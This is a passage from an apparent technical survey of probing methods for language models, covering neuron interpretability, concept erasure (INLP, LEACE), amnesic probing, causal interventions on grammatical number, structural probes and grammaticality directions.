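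Cammarata counts a unit's positive and negative activations separately, as two poles. In the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. An earlier project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of units interpretable, even by its most generous measure. He attributes the change to better tools and newer models. For example, one unit responded to stories about the Titanic and apparently also to unrelated text. The next word in many of those passages was "boat", but the tool missed this because it examined only the preceding text.

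The 90% estimate depends on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. One of his units first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself". The unit's history makes the connection clear, but someone who saw only the final unit might call these patterns unrelated. The estimate also depends on whether weak activations count. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work.

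Testing whether a description predicts a unit's behaviour avoids some of this ambiguity. Cammarata and his colleagues did this in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to the essay. They report that units are predictable and that short descriptions are enough.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, obtained similar results in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by studying what units do instead of what activates them. An MLP unit always adds the same vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. They found that a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One unit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active when the text concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it concerns the writer of the fourth Gospel. In both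 cases, the unit makes the word "John" more likely. Because a probe uses only activations, a researcher relying on one could wrongly conclude that the unit has two meanings or is about religion.

### Choosing between units and directions

Even if most units have a single function, a property such as grammatical number could be spread over hundreds of them, each doing one understandable thing, such as responding to a particular group of plural nouns. Shone and Dunlap found this pattern for facts. They usually had to change many units before a model got a fact wrong, but those units generally represented concepts related to that fact.

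A model can also need a large number of units even when they are a small share of its total. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many MLP units 23 open models had to keep for each token to limit the rise in prediction loss to 2.9%. The largest Gemma 3 model needed a smaller share of its units than the smallest (21.5% versus 37.9%), but about twenty times as many units.

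A direction is usually better than individual units for predicting a property from labelled examples. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected units by their top-activating passages, their descriptions and their effects on the output, without training a probe. These units usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but they steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Units are therefore attractive when there are no labels or when the aim is to trace how a network computes something.

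When labels are available, a researcher can fit sparse probes with one, two, ten and more MLP units and compare them with a linear probe on the whole layer. If a one-unit probe scores almost as well as the full probe on new data, that unit's inputs and outputs are worth examining, as is the effect of switching it off. If the score keeps rising up to hundreds of units, a list of the top ten would be misleading, and testing the full probe's direction as a whole makes more sense.

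## Testing whether the network uses what the probe finds

A probe can pass all the earlier checks even if the network doesn't use the property the probe finds. To test for use, researchers change the activations along the probe's direction and measure how the output changes.

### Idle information

A probe may decode information that the network's output does not depend on. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested for this by training networks on a task that a given property could not help with. The task was natural language inference, in which the network receives two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. They took sentence pairs from MultiNLI, a standard collection, and kept only those with past-tense main verbs in both sentences. Tense never varies in the remaining 69,652 training pairs, so it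 can't help the network tell implication from contradiction. They built two more datasets this way, one with only singular subjects and one with only singular objects. For comparison, they trained the same networks on equally large samples of ordinary MultiNLI pairs.

They then probed all the networks for the three properties, using sentences in which the properties did vary. These are the results for a recurrent network that averages its states over the sentence:

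| Property | Probe accuracy, property varied in training | Probe accuracy, property constant in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Subject number | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Object number | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Making a property useless never lowered the probe's accuracy by more than 2.6 points in any of the four kinds of network trained. Chance accuracy is 50%. Memorised words do not explain the scores, because the words that reveal each label never occurred in both the training and test sets.

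Much of the information came from the networks' pre-trained word embeddings. When the researchers trained a network on the full MultiNLI data starting from random embeddings, the accuracy for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Training rewards correct answers and usually doesn't remove surplus information, so a network can retain tense from its word embeddings without needing it.

The automatic labels used for filtering matched those of an established benchmark only 88% to 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably slipped in. A second experiment avoids this problem. Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to decide whether two strings of the letters a and b start with the same letter, and inserted a c at a random place in half of the strings. The c doesn't affect the answer, but a probe still detected it well above chance. Networks with fewer units retained less information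 about the c.

These experiments show that a network can encode a property its task does not require. The network's output may still depend on that property by accident, so testing whether the output would stay the same if the property changed requires an intervention.

### Erasing a direction

The simplest intervention removes the probe's direction from the representation. If w is the probe's list of weights, the researcher multiplies each representation h by

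P = I − ww′ / ‖w‖²

Here I is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged, w′ is w written as a row, and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Multiplying out gives

Ph = h − (w · h / ‖w‖²) w

The singular noun in the earlier two-unit example has activations (0.5, 4), and the probe has weights (1, 0). The weighted sum w · h is 0.5 and ‖w‖² is 1, so the researcher subtracts 0.5 × (1, 0) and gets (0, 4). The probe's weighted sum is now 0 for this noun, as it would be for any noun after this step, so the probe does no better than chance. The researcher puts (0, 4) back into the network, runs the remaining layers and compares the output with the original.

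One projection often doesn't remove all the information a probe can use. The probe with weights (1, −0.5) also classified all four training nouns correctly. Removing its direction turns the singular nouns (3, 1) and (1, 1) into (1, 2) and (0.6, 1.2), and the plural nouns (−1, 1) and (−3, 1) into (0.2, 0.4) and (−0.2, −0.4). The old probe fails on these vectors, but a new one can still separate singular from plural by testing whether the first activation is above 0.4.

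*Null It Out* (2020) therefore repeats the procedure, a method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). The researcher trains a probe, removes its direction, trains another probe on what remains, and continues until no probe does better than always guessing the most common answer. In the example, the second probe's direction is (1, 2), and removing it turns all four nouns into (0, 0), which erases number along with everything else the two units held.

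*LEACE* (2023) replaces the repeated projections with a single formula. It relies on a proof that no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than a constant answer if, and only if, every class has the same average representation. For a convex loss such as cross-entropy, a linear probe's average loss is at least as high as it would be if each example sat at its class average. If the averages coincide, nothing is left to tell the classes apart. For a two-way property, the formula simplifies to

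r(h) = h − δ × [δ′Σ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δ′Σ⁻¹δ]

where δ is the difference between the class averages, μ is the overall average, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the units vary together. (If some unit never varies, a pseudo-inverse takes the place of Σ⁻¹.) Every vector moves along δ, by an amount that takes the correlations between units into account. Among all edits of the form Ah + b that equalise the class averages, this one changes the representations least, as measured by the average squared distance. For the noun (0.5, 4) it gives (0, 4), the same result as the first probe.

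LEACE removes at most one direction for a property with two values, whereas INLP may remove dozens. A simpler method, mean projection, removes the direction between the class averages in one step. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), mean projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the similarities between other words less. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) proposes using either of these two methods to test what a network uses. The best-known tests, however, used INLP.

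### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) erased six properties from BERT's final layer and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. In their first experiment, the input sentence included that word, so BERT's accuracy before erasure was 94%. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen directions.

| Property | Most common answer | Probe accuracy | Directions removed, of 768 | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
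|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 11.4% | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 13.2% | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 31.8% | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 86.1% | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3% | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 58.5% | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The network does not appear to use phrase boundaries at this layer. Probes predicted them about 25 points better than always guessing the most common answer, but erasing them did not hurt the network's performance. Part of speech does matter, since erasing the 12 tags lowered performance by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by fewer than 5. The evidence is poor for Elazar and colleagues' claim that dependency labels are also important, because INLP had removed nearly the whole representation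 space and random removal did almost as much damage.

The study reports that probe accuracy had almost no correlation with a property's effect on word prediction. With only six properties, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant, so the test was unlikely to detect a relationship even if one existed. The result for phrase boundaries is better evidence, because one clear case is enough to show that a property can be easy to decode but unimportant for the output.

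Elazar and colleagues also checked whether the erasure removed more than the property. They attached the correct label to each erased vector and retrained the output layer. For the 12 parts of speech, accuracy recovered to 97.3%, so the labels could make up for whatever the erasure had removed. For dependency labels, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%.

BERT's errors also fit the property the researchers erased. When they hid a word and BERT had to guess it from context, erasing part-of-speech information lowered accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82.3% to 16.6%, but on nouns only from 42.9% to 34.3%. In the sentences the researchers inspected, BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final". General damage to the network would be less likely to turn grammatical words into nouns and verbs.

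### Following number from the noun to the verb

It is easier to test whether a network uses a property when the task cannot be solved without it. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) used subject-verb agreement, which depends on grammatical number. They hid the verb in sentences such as "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies" and checked whether BERT gave "goes" a higher probability than "go". Then they used INLP to erase number from one layer at a time, either at the subject noun or at the hidden verb. The table shows how many points agreement accuracy fell.

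| Layer | Number erased at the noun | Number erased at the hidden verb |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 32 | 4 |
| 3 | 29 | 1 |
| 6 | 22 | 1 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 29 |
| 11 | 0 | 33 |
| 12 | 0 | 23 |

Removing the same number of random directions never lowered performance by more than 6 points. The pattern suggests that BERT takes the number from the noun in the earlier layers and relies on a copy at the verb in the later ones. A linear probe could read the noun's number almost perfectly at every layer, but from layer 9 onwards BERT did not use that information for this prediction.

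Lasri and colleagues erased directions learned from verbs from the representations of nouns, and found no effect. Erasing noun directions from verbs had no effect either. BERT therefore uses separate codes for grammatical number in nouns and in verbs. A single probe trained on both kinds of word was nearly perfect, so its score did not show that the codes were separate.

The researchers also blocked attention, the mechanism that passes information between positions in a transformer, to trace how information gets from the noun to the hidden verb. Performance fell by about 10 points when the hidden verb could not attend to the noun and by up to 40 when no word could, so much of the information travels through other words in the sentence.

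### Pushing a representation across the boundary

Erasing a property should make the network worse at a task that needs it, but many other kinds of damage would too. Changing the property's value allows a more specific prediction. If the network uses grammatical number, shifting its representation of a singular subject towards plural should make a plural verb more likely.

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, tried this on an LSTM language model. They let the network read a sentence up to its subject, used probes to predict the verb's number from the activations, and then nudged the activations to bring the probes' answers closer to the truth. For a logistic probe with the usual loss, such a nudge is

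h ← h − η(p − z)w

where p is the probability that the probe gives to "singular", z is 1 for singular and 0 for plural, and η sets the size of the step. Giulianelli and colleagues used η = 0.5. A step of this size towards the plural would move the noun (0.5, 4) to about (0.19, 4), closer to the boundary but not across it.

After the nudge, the LSTM processed the rest of the sentence normally. Its accuracy on agreement rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on natural sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on versions with random words of the same grammatical type. The first gain is only three more correct answers out of 41, and the second is 18 more out of 369. The probes' readings also stayed more accurate for the rest of the sentence, which suggests that the LSTM carried the corrected grammatical number forward.

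*Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) made larger changes and predicted in advance where those changes should have no effect. The property altered was whether a word lies inside a relative clause. In "The skater the officers love [is/are] happy", the missing verb lies outside the clause "the officers love", so it should agree with "skater". If BERT wrongly treated the verb as inside the clause, it should give "are" a higher probability than "is".

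They used INLP to find eight directions that separate words inside such clauses from words outside. For each direction, they took the part of the verb's representation along it, gave that part the sign that matches the value they wanted, and multiplied it by 4. The same operation on the noun (0.5, 4) with the probe (1, 0) splits the noun into (0.5, 0) and (0, 4), then reverses the first part and multiplies it by 4, which gives (−2, 4). The probe's probability of "singular" falls from 0.62 to 0.12.

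- Pushing the verb "inside" the clause raised the average probability of the wrong verb form from 8% by as much as 14 points, with the largest effect in layer 7 of 12.
- Pushing it further "outside" lowered that probability by at most 2 points, since there was little room for improvement. On sentences BERT had originally got wrong, it fell by up to 16 points.
- When both nouns had the same number, or the sentence had no relative clause, the changes had no significant effect.
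- Changes along random directions had small effects that did not follow the predicted pattern.

Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on other types, though less strongly. As with number, probes found information in places where the network did not use it. They could detect the clause boundaries in every layer, but only changes to the middle layers affected the verb as predicted. These predicted effects are stronger evidence of use than a drop in accuracy, because random damage would be unlikely to cause the expected errors in the expected sentences without affecting the others.

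### Three objections to interventions

#### Erasing one property can damage another

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, show that amnesic probing can make it look as if a network uses a property when it doesn't. A probe may give weight to features that merely correlate with the property, so erasing its direction removes part of those features too. They prove that this can happen even when the property's own features are enough for perfect accuracy, because a probe that also uses the correlated features can separate the classes by a wider margin. For example, projecting out the direction of the two-unit probe with weights (1, −0.5) mixes the two units.

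To test this, the researchers trained classifiers on data in which a property was constant, so the classifiers could not have learned to use it. One classifier decided whether two sentences contradict each other and had no reason to rely on negation words such as "never", so erasing negation with INLP should have left it unharmed. But enough rounds of INLP reduced it to guessing at every level of correlation between negation and contradiction in the data used for erasure, except zero. Classifiers of tweets fell below 60% accuracy when the researchers erased the author's gender or race.

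A researcher using amnesic probing would wrongly conclude that these classifiers used the erased properties. Removing random directions as a control is not enough to prevent this mistake, because random directions rarely coincide with the features a task depends on. Kumar and colleagues recommend first trying an erasure method on a classifier known not to use the property. Balancing the probe's training data so that the property does not correlate with the task also helps. Ravfogel and colleagues did something similar by putting every verb in their probe's training sentences in the past tense, which does not show number except in "was" and "were".

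SPLINCE, a newer method described in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), erases a property while preserving the covariance between the representation and the task's labels. The paper also examines a stricter condition for erasure, in which the property must be undetectable within each group of examples that share a task label.

This objection applies less to the agreement results. BERT can't solve the task without number, so the conclusion that it uses number could not be wrong. The experiment could still have located the wrong features, for instance if the erased directions also helped BERT recognise the subject. Comparing two forms of one verb would not reveal damage to that ability, but checking BERT's other predictions after the erasure might.

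#### Non-linear traces remain

Linear erasure can leave behind information that later layers can use. In the earlier example, where no linear probe can detect number, both class averages are already (0, 0), so LEACE changes nothing, but the next layer could still recover the noun's number. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that even a linear probe's ranking may remain informative. If three singular nouns score −1, −1 and 2 and three plural nouns all score 0, the averages are equal, but the plural noun scores higher in two thirds of the singular-plural pairs.

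Elazar and colleagues found that later layers of BERT restored information they had erased. When they removed part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers scored only 6 to 13 points below normal. *LEACE* proposes preventing this recovery with concept scrubbing, which erases the property again at every layer. *Shielded Representations* (2023) instead uses the gradients of a non-linear probe to erase what that probe detects.

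No method can erase every trace of a property and leave the rest of the representation intact. Identifying a noun as "letters" also reveals that it is plural, so removing all information about number would mean removing the information that identifies the noun. A researcher can only make the property unavailable to a stated family of probes, and has to justify the choice of family, just as when measuring usable information.

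#### The altered activations may be unnatural

After erasure, every noun in the two-unit example has a first activation of 0, a value that none of the training nouns had. The network's later layers never learned to handle such input, so a bad prediction may result only from the unfamiliar value. Multiplying a component by 4 makes this problem worse. Giulianelli and colleagues checked for the problem by comparing the LSTM's predictions for the other words with and without the nudge. In the sentence "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", the nudge hardly changed those predictions, but it turned the network's slight preference for "suggest" into a clear preference for "suggests".

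Small steps, random directions and checks on unrelated predictions all reduce the risk. Another remedy is activation patching, which copies activations from a second, real input. A researcher could take only the component along w from a plural noun, say −1, and insert it into the singular noun's activations to get (−1, 4). The network does produce this value, though the combination may still be unusual. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), erasure measures the effect of removing the information, while patching tests whether the information is enough to produce the behaviour.

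### When a network represents a property

*Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses three criteria that Harding proposed in 2023 for deciding whether a language model's activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property.

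The third criterion rules out states that merely correlate with something. *Use and usability* (2026) gives the example of a person who reaches to the left of an object because they are wearing prisms that shift the visual scene. The shift is systematic, so the person's visual states carry as much information about the object's position as anyone else's, and that information alone gives no reason to call those states mistaken. *Representation in large language models* rejects the criterion, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself.

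Grammatical number in the LSTM of Giulianelli and colleagues meets all three, though the evidence for use is modest:

- **Information.** On sentences where the LSTM chose the right verb, a probe on the second layer's memory cells recovered the number with an average accuracy of 91%.
- **Use.** Correcting the number at the subject improved the choice of verb.
- **Misrepresentation.** On sentences with the wrong verb, the same probes averaged 65%. After a misleading noun such as "keys" in "The boy that holds the keys", probes trained for particular positions fell below chance.

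Giulianelli and colleagues interpret the low scores as a loss of information about number. Scores below chance fit misrepresentation better, because a probe that found no information would be right half the time. A probe that is usually wrong suggests that the activations encode the number of the misleading noun. For BERT, the evidence that the model encodes number and uses it is stronger, but Lasri and colleagues did not test for misrepresentation.

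Even when all three criteria are met, it can be unclear what the state represents. If it occurs with plural subjects and sometimes with singular subjects near a plural noun, it might mean "plural subject" and occasionally be wrong, or it might mean "plural subject or nearby plural noun" and be right each time. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the content depends partly on how later parts of the system use the state. In the LSTM, the state helps to select a verb that should agree with the subject, which supports the reading "plural subject" and means that the state is in error when it occurs with a singular subject. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) notes that some theories of content do not start from information and could suggest other tests.

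#### The decoder's dictum

Neuroscientists face the same question but are less able to intervene. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) criticise what they call the decoder's dictum, the principle that decoding information from brain activity is strong evidence that the activity represents it. Supporters of the dictum argue that brain cells combine signals roughly as a linear classifier does, so the brain can use whatever the classifier can extract. The usual defence of linear probes on neural networks is much the same argument, applied to the network's next layer instead of brain cells.

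Ritchie and colleagues reply that a linear classifier uses any difference it can find, which may not be the one the brain uses. In one study, decoders identified the direction of motion with 86% accuracy from the primary visual cortex but only 65% from V5/MT+, a region specialised for motion. A decoder can also recover one code from data represented in another. In a simulation, *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* recovered the binary form of numbers from their decimal features, because each form determines the other.

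Ritchie and colleagues argue that even when a decoder predicts behaviour, the brain may not use the information in the decoded region, because that information may only correlate with what the brain uses elsewhere. Similarly, the noun's number in BERT's last layers would predict the verb BERT chooses, yet erasing it there has no effect. Ritchie and colleagues suggest testing whether the structure of the activity predicts behaviour through a psychological model. For example, people classify an object faster when its brain response lies further from the classifier's boundary. Researchers can test a neural network more directly by changing its activations, so the evidence on agreement is better than the evidence Ritchie and colleagues criticise. Their warning still applies to any network study that reports only a probe score.

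### What a failed probe leaves open

Elazar and colleagues write that if a probe does no better than chance, the model cannot use the information. That claim is too strong for a linear probe, which fails in the example with equal class averages even though the next layer could recover the number. Ritchie and colleagues describe a similar failure in macaques. Recordings from single cells showed that some brain regions strongly represent a face's identity, but researchers could not decode it from scans of the same regions.

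A failure in a well-powered test shows that the chosen kind of probe cannot extract the property, as labelled, from that layer and position. It is little evidence about other layers or positions. In BERT, for example, a masked verb carries no information about number at layer 0, where it is only a placeholder, but carries nearly all of it by the middle layers. The labels also matter. A linear probe failed to track Othello discs labelled "black" and "white" but succeeded when they were labelled "mine" and "theirs".

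Interventions that have no effect need the same care. Ravichander and colleagues argue that if a network keeps its accuracy after researchers suppress a property, it did not need the property for the task. That follows only if the suppression removed every copy the network could use. Ravfogel and colleagues are more cautious about negative results, since their method changes only what linear classifiers detect. A single test can also mislead. In the agreement experiment, someone who erased number only from the noun at layer 10 would have found no effect and might have concluded that BERT ignores the subject's number, because BERT had already copied that number to the verb.

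## Grammar: what probing has established

The evidence on grammar is strongest for subject-verb agreement, where researchers altered a network's activations for grammatical number and changed which verb form it gave a higher probability. For parts of speech, sentence trees and grammaticality in general, most of the evidence is probe scores from studies that have passed different checks.

### Which layers are best for grammar

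Early layer-by-layer studies used ELMo and BERT, which much larger language models have since replaced. *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories* (Starace, Papakostas and colleagues, 2023) summarises the main results. Tenney, Das and Pavlick reported in 2019 that BERT's layers follow the order in which older language software processed a sentence. Lower layers were better for parts of speech and other local grammar, and higher layers for meaning, such as who did what to whom. The same year, Liu and colleagues found that BERT's vectors also carry information about phrases and dependency labels.

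Later checks weakened the claim about order more than the claim that the information is present. Kunz and Kuhlmann showed that a probe could produce a similar pattern just by recovering neighbouring words. Researchers using conditional probing found that part-of-speech information remains in much deeper layers of RoBERTa than simpler comparisons had suggested.

Starace and colleagues probed RoBERTa and its multilingual counterpart, XLM-R, at five of their 12 layers. For English, they chose layer 3 of RoBERTa and layer 9 of XLM-R for both parts of speech and dependency labels. For Greek, they chose layer 12 for parts of speech and layer 9 for dependency labels, the reverse of the expected order. They did not choose layers by accuracy alone, so these may not be the highest-scoring layers, but the results give little support to a fixed order across models and languages.

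In one study, a part-of-speech probe passed a control task, with 96% accuracy on real tags and 63% on random ones. The researchers then subtracted the average vector for auxiliaries, such as "has" in "has done", from the vectors of ordinary verbs, and the probe's accuracy on those verbs fell by 53%. Subtracting the average verb vector from auxiliaries lowered accuracy by only 11%, and subtracting random vectors had little effect. Related word classes therefore seem to share part of their representation, though the experiment measured the effect on the probe's accuracy, not on the model's own predictions.

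In newer models, probes for grammar usually work best near the middle layers, but the exact depth varies, so a finding about layer 9 in one model is little guide to layer 9 in another. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) trained probes for sentence trees on 32 models and found that the best layer was in the first half of most of them. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in six models. The best layer was 8 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B and 10 of 16 in Llama-3.2-1B.

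### The structural probe

A part-of-speech probe classifies one word at a time, so it cannot show whether a network represents the sentence as a whole. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) tested whether a sentence's word vectors are arranged like its dependency tree, so that words close together in the tree have vectors that are close together.

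A network needs most of its activations for other things, so the probe first applies a table of weights, B, that can stretch some directions and ignore others. For words i and j with vectors h_i and h_j, the predicted distance is

‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²

This is the squared length of the difference between the two vectors after B has transformed it. The true distance, d_T, is the number of arcs on the path between the two words in the tree. Training looks for the B that minimises

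Σ over sentences (1/n²) Σ over i, j |d_T(i, j) − ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²|

where n is the number of words in the sentence. Dividing by n² stops long sentences, which have many more pairs of words, from dominating.

Take the sentence "Ann often sings". Both "Ann" and "often" depend on "sings", so each is one step from the verb and they are two steps from each other. Suppose the network has three units, with these activations:

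- Ann: (3, 1, 4)
- often: (2, 2, 0)
- sings: (2, 1, 7)

If B keeps the first two units and drops the third, the difference between "Ann" and "sings" is (1, 0), which has squared length 1. The difference between "often" and "sings" is (0, 1), which also has squared length 1, and the difference between "Ann" and "often" is (1, −1), which has squared length 2. All three match the distances in the tree. Without B, the squared distances would be 10, 50 and 18, and linking the two closest pairs would wrongly put "Ann" at the centre of the sentence.

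Hewitt and Manning squared the distances because this worked better in practice, and geometry may explain why. If each arc in the parse tree is a step of length 1 at right angles to all the others, then by Pythagoras's theorem the squared distance between two words equals the number of arcs between them. Unsquared distances cannot fit even a verb with three dependents. Each dependent would be 1 from the verb and 2 from the other dependents, so every pair would have to lie on exactly opposite sides of the verb, which is impossible with three.

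To turn predicted distances into a tree, the researcher connects the closest pair of words, then the next closest, and so on, skipping any connection that would close a loop. The result is called a minimum spanning tree. If the predictions for the example were 0.9 for "often" and "sings", 1.2 for "Ann" and "sings", and 1.6 for "Ann" and "often", the tree would connect the first two pairs, both correctly. If the last prediction were 1.1 instead, the tree would connect "Ann" to "often" rather than to "sings", and only one connection would be right.

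The share of correct connections is called the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS). It ignores punctuation, the type of each connection and its direction (which word depends on which). To recover the direction, Hewitt and Manning trained a second probe in which ‖Bh‖² predicts how many steps a word is from the root of the tree, usually the main verb.

They tested both probes on the Penn Treebank, a collection of annotated newspaper sentences:

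| Representation | UUAS | Root found |
|---|---|---|
| Each word connected to the next | 48.9% | 2.9% |
| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8% | 54.3% |
| Average of ELMo's word vectors, weighted towards nearby words | 51.7% | 54.3% |
| Untrained LSTM on ELMo's word vectors | 59.8% | 64.4% |
| ELMo, first layer | 77.0% | 86.5% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 88.0% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 89.4% |

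Connecting each word to the next gets nearly half of the connections right, so a UUAS of 50% would barely beat that baseline. The trained ELMo layer beats the untrained LSTM by 17 points, which is good evidence that training contributed to the tree-like arrangement. BERT had no untrained counterpart in this comparison. Limiting B to 64 or 128 output dimensions barely reduced accuracy, although the models have 768 or 1,024 units per layer, so the tree takes up a fairly small part of the space.

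Part of the result came from meaning, however, as the nonsense-word tests of Hall Maudslay and Cotterell showed.

#### Longer and deeper sentences

*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) tested structural probes on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Mistral and Llama 2, and on BERT-large. It also used the polar probe, which extends the structural probe to predict the direction and type of each connection.

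In ordinary English text, the probes were less accurate when connected words were further apart and when the connection was deeper in the tree. At a depth of ten, they did about as well as distances between the raw activations, which use no trained B. The predictability of a word made little difference, which counts against the idea that the probes only recover common word combinations.

The researchers then generated 80,000 sentences in which they could vary one factor at a time. Adding adverbs, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", separates the subject from its verb without adding another noun. A separation of three words lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points. When a single phrase containing another noun came between subject and verb, as in "The keys to the cabinet are big", the probe tended to connect the verb to "cabinet" as well as to "keys", which gives a wrong tree.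 It made more mistakes when the two nouns had the same number.

Most connections in the training text join neighbouring words, so the probes may have learned to favour short ones. The models may also encode the tree in a way that no linear B can recover, or encode it imperfectly. Diego-Simón and colleagues leave all three possibilities open. The probes beat both the raw activations and a word-order baseline, so larger models also contain decodable information about sentence trees. But a high average score does not show that this information is reliable for the long connections that make sentence structure interesting.

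### Grammaticality as a direction

Grammaticality differs from probability. "The key to the cabinets are on the table" is ungrammatical, but the mistake is common, and a language model may give the sentence a higher probability than a long grammatical sentence about an unusual event. Two studies from 2026 tested whether models' activations separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in a way that the probabilities the models assign do not.

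Li and Kim fitted difference-of-means probes to example sentences from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook, using their accompanying judgements. Each probe used 1,600 of these sentences, represented by the final layer's vector at the closing punctuation mark. Li and Kim subtracted the average vector for that mark so that the difference between a full stop and a question mark could not help the probes.

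They tested the probe on a different benchmark, BLiMP, which consists of minimal pairs. Each pair is two nearly identical sentences, only one of which is grammatical, such as "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself". BLiMP has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, called paradigms, each testing one grammatical contrast. The probe never saw these sentences in training, so cues specific to the textbook examples should be of little help.

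Probes on all 25 models beat the shuffled-label probes by the required 5 points on at least some paradigms. The share of paradigms ranged from 13.4% for Pythia-14M, the smallest model, to 94.0% for Qwen3-14B, the largest, and model size was the best predictor of success. The signal is widespread but weak, as successful probes in related English tests averaged 66.6% accuracy in the five models with the strongest results.

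A further experiment used 40 paradigms, fitting a probe to one and testing it on another. At the end of the sentence, probes were 6.6 points more accurate when both paradigms involved the same type of grammatical contrast. But leaving out those pairs lowered the share of successful tests by only 2.2 points, so the direction is not specific to one kind of error.

#### Probability, plausibility and other languages

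Li and Kim checked whether the direction merely reflects probability by fitting probes to improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. A probe that relied on probability should then fail on ordinary test sentences. The largest drop in any model was 3.2 points.

The researchers also tested the grammar probes on contrasts in truth, plausibility, how easily a reader can picture the event, and similar properties. The probes succeeded in 11.2% of these tests, compared with 55.9% of tests on other kinds of grammatical error, so there is some overlap between grammar and these properties. To see how much the overlap mattered, the researchers removed the part of each grammar probe's direction that lay along the direction for these properties, and the probes worked almost as well as before. Removing the average direction of other grammar probes made them fail, which shows that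 the method could have detected it if the probes had relied on the other properties.

In the Llama models, probes fitted to English transferred to French, German, Hebrew, Russian and Chinese with only a small loss. The loss was much larger in OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B. This difference illustrates Lee and colleagues' argument that claims about linear representations are well defined only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset.

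#### A stronger probe trained on damaged sentences

Wang and colleagues trained a logistic regression probe without human judgements. They took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and damaged a copy of each by inserting up to five random words, deleting up to five words, or shuffling five consecutive words. The probe learned to distinguish the originals from the damaged copies, and the researchers chose the layer where it did best on held-out sentences of the same kind. The labels are imperfect, since the language model Claude Opus 4.6 judged about 6% of the damaged sentences acceptable and about 6% of the originals unacceptable.

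The probes were trained on crude errors, so their success on BLiMP's subtler ones is informative. On BLiMP's minimal pairs, the probes scored the grammatical sentence higher 80% to 88% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 75% to 80% for probability per word. The probe's advantage was 13 percentage points for Gemma-2-9B but only about one point for OLMo-3-7B.

The probes' advantage over probabilities was larger without matched pairs. When Wang and colleagues compared any grammatical BLiMP sentence with any ungrammatical one, the probes had an AUC of 0.71 to 0.79, while probabilities had an AUC of 0.58 to 0.62. Probabilities should do worse on this comparison because they also depend on how rare the words and the described event are. On pairs that differ only in plausibility, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", probabilities did better than the probes.

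The probe's scores were only moderately correlated with the probabilities, at 0.09 to 0.47. Adding the probability to the probe's input did not consistently improve its performance. However, a separate probe could recover much of the probability from the activations, so the same vectors contain both kinds of information.

Wang and colleagues also restricted the probe to 0.01% of the entries across all the layers' vectors, roughly ten numbers, and it still worked well on BLiMP. Random selections of the same size did worse but also had some success. The signal is therefore spread widely, though a few entries carry an unusually large share of it.

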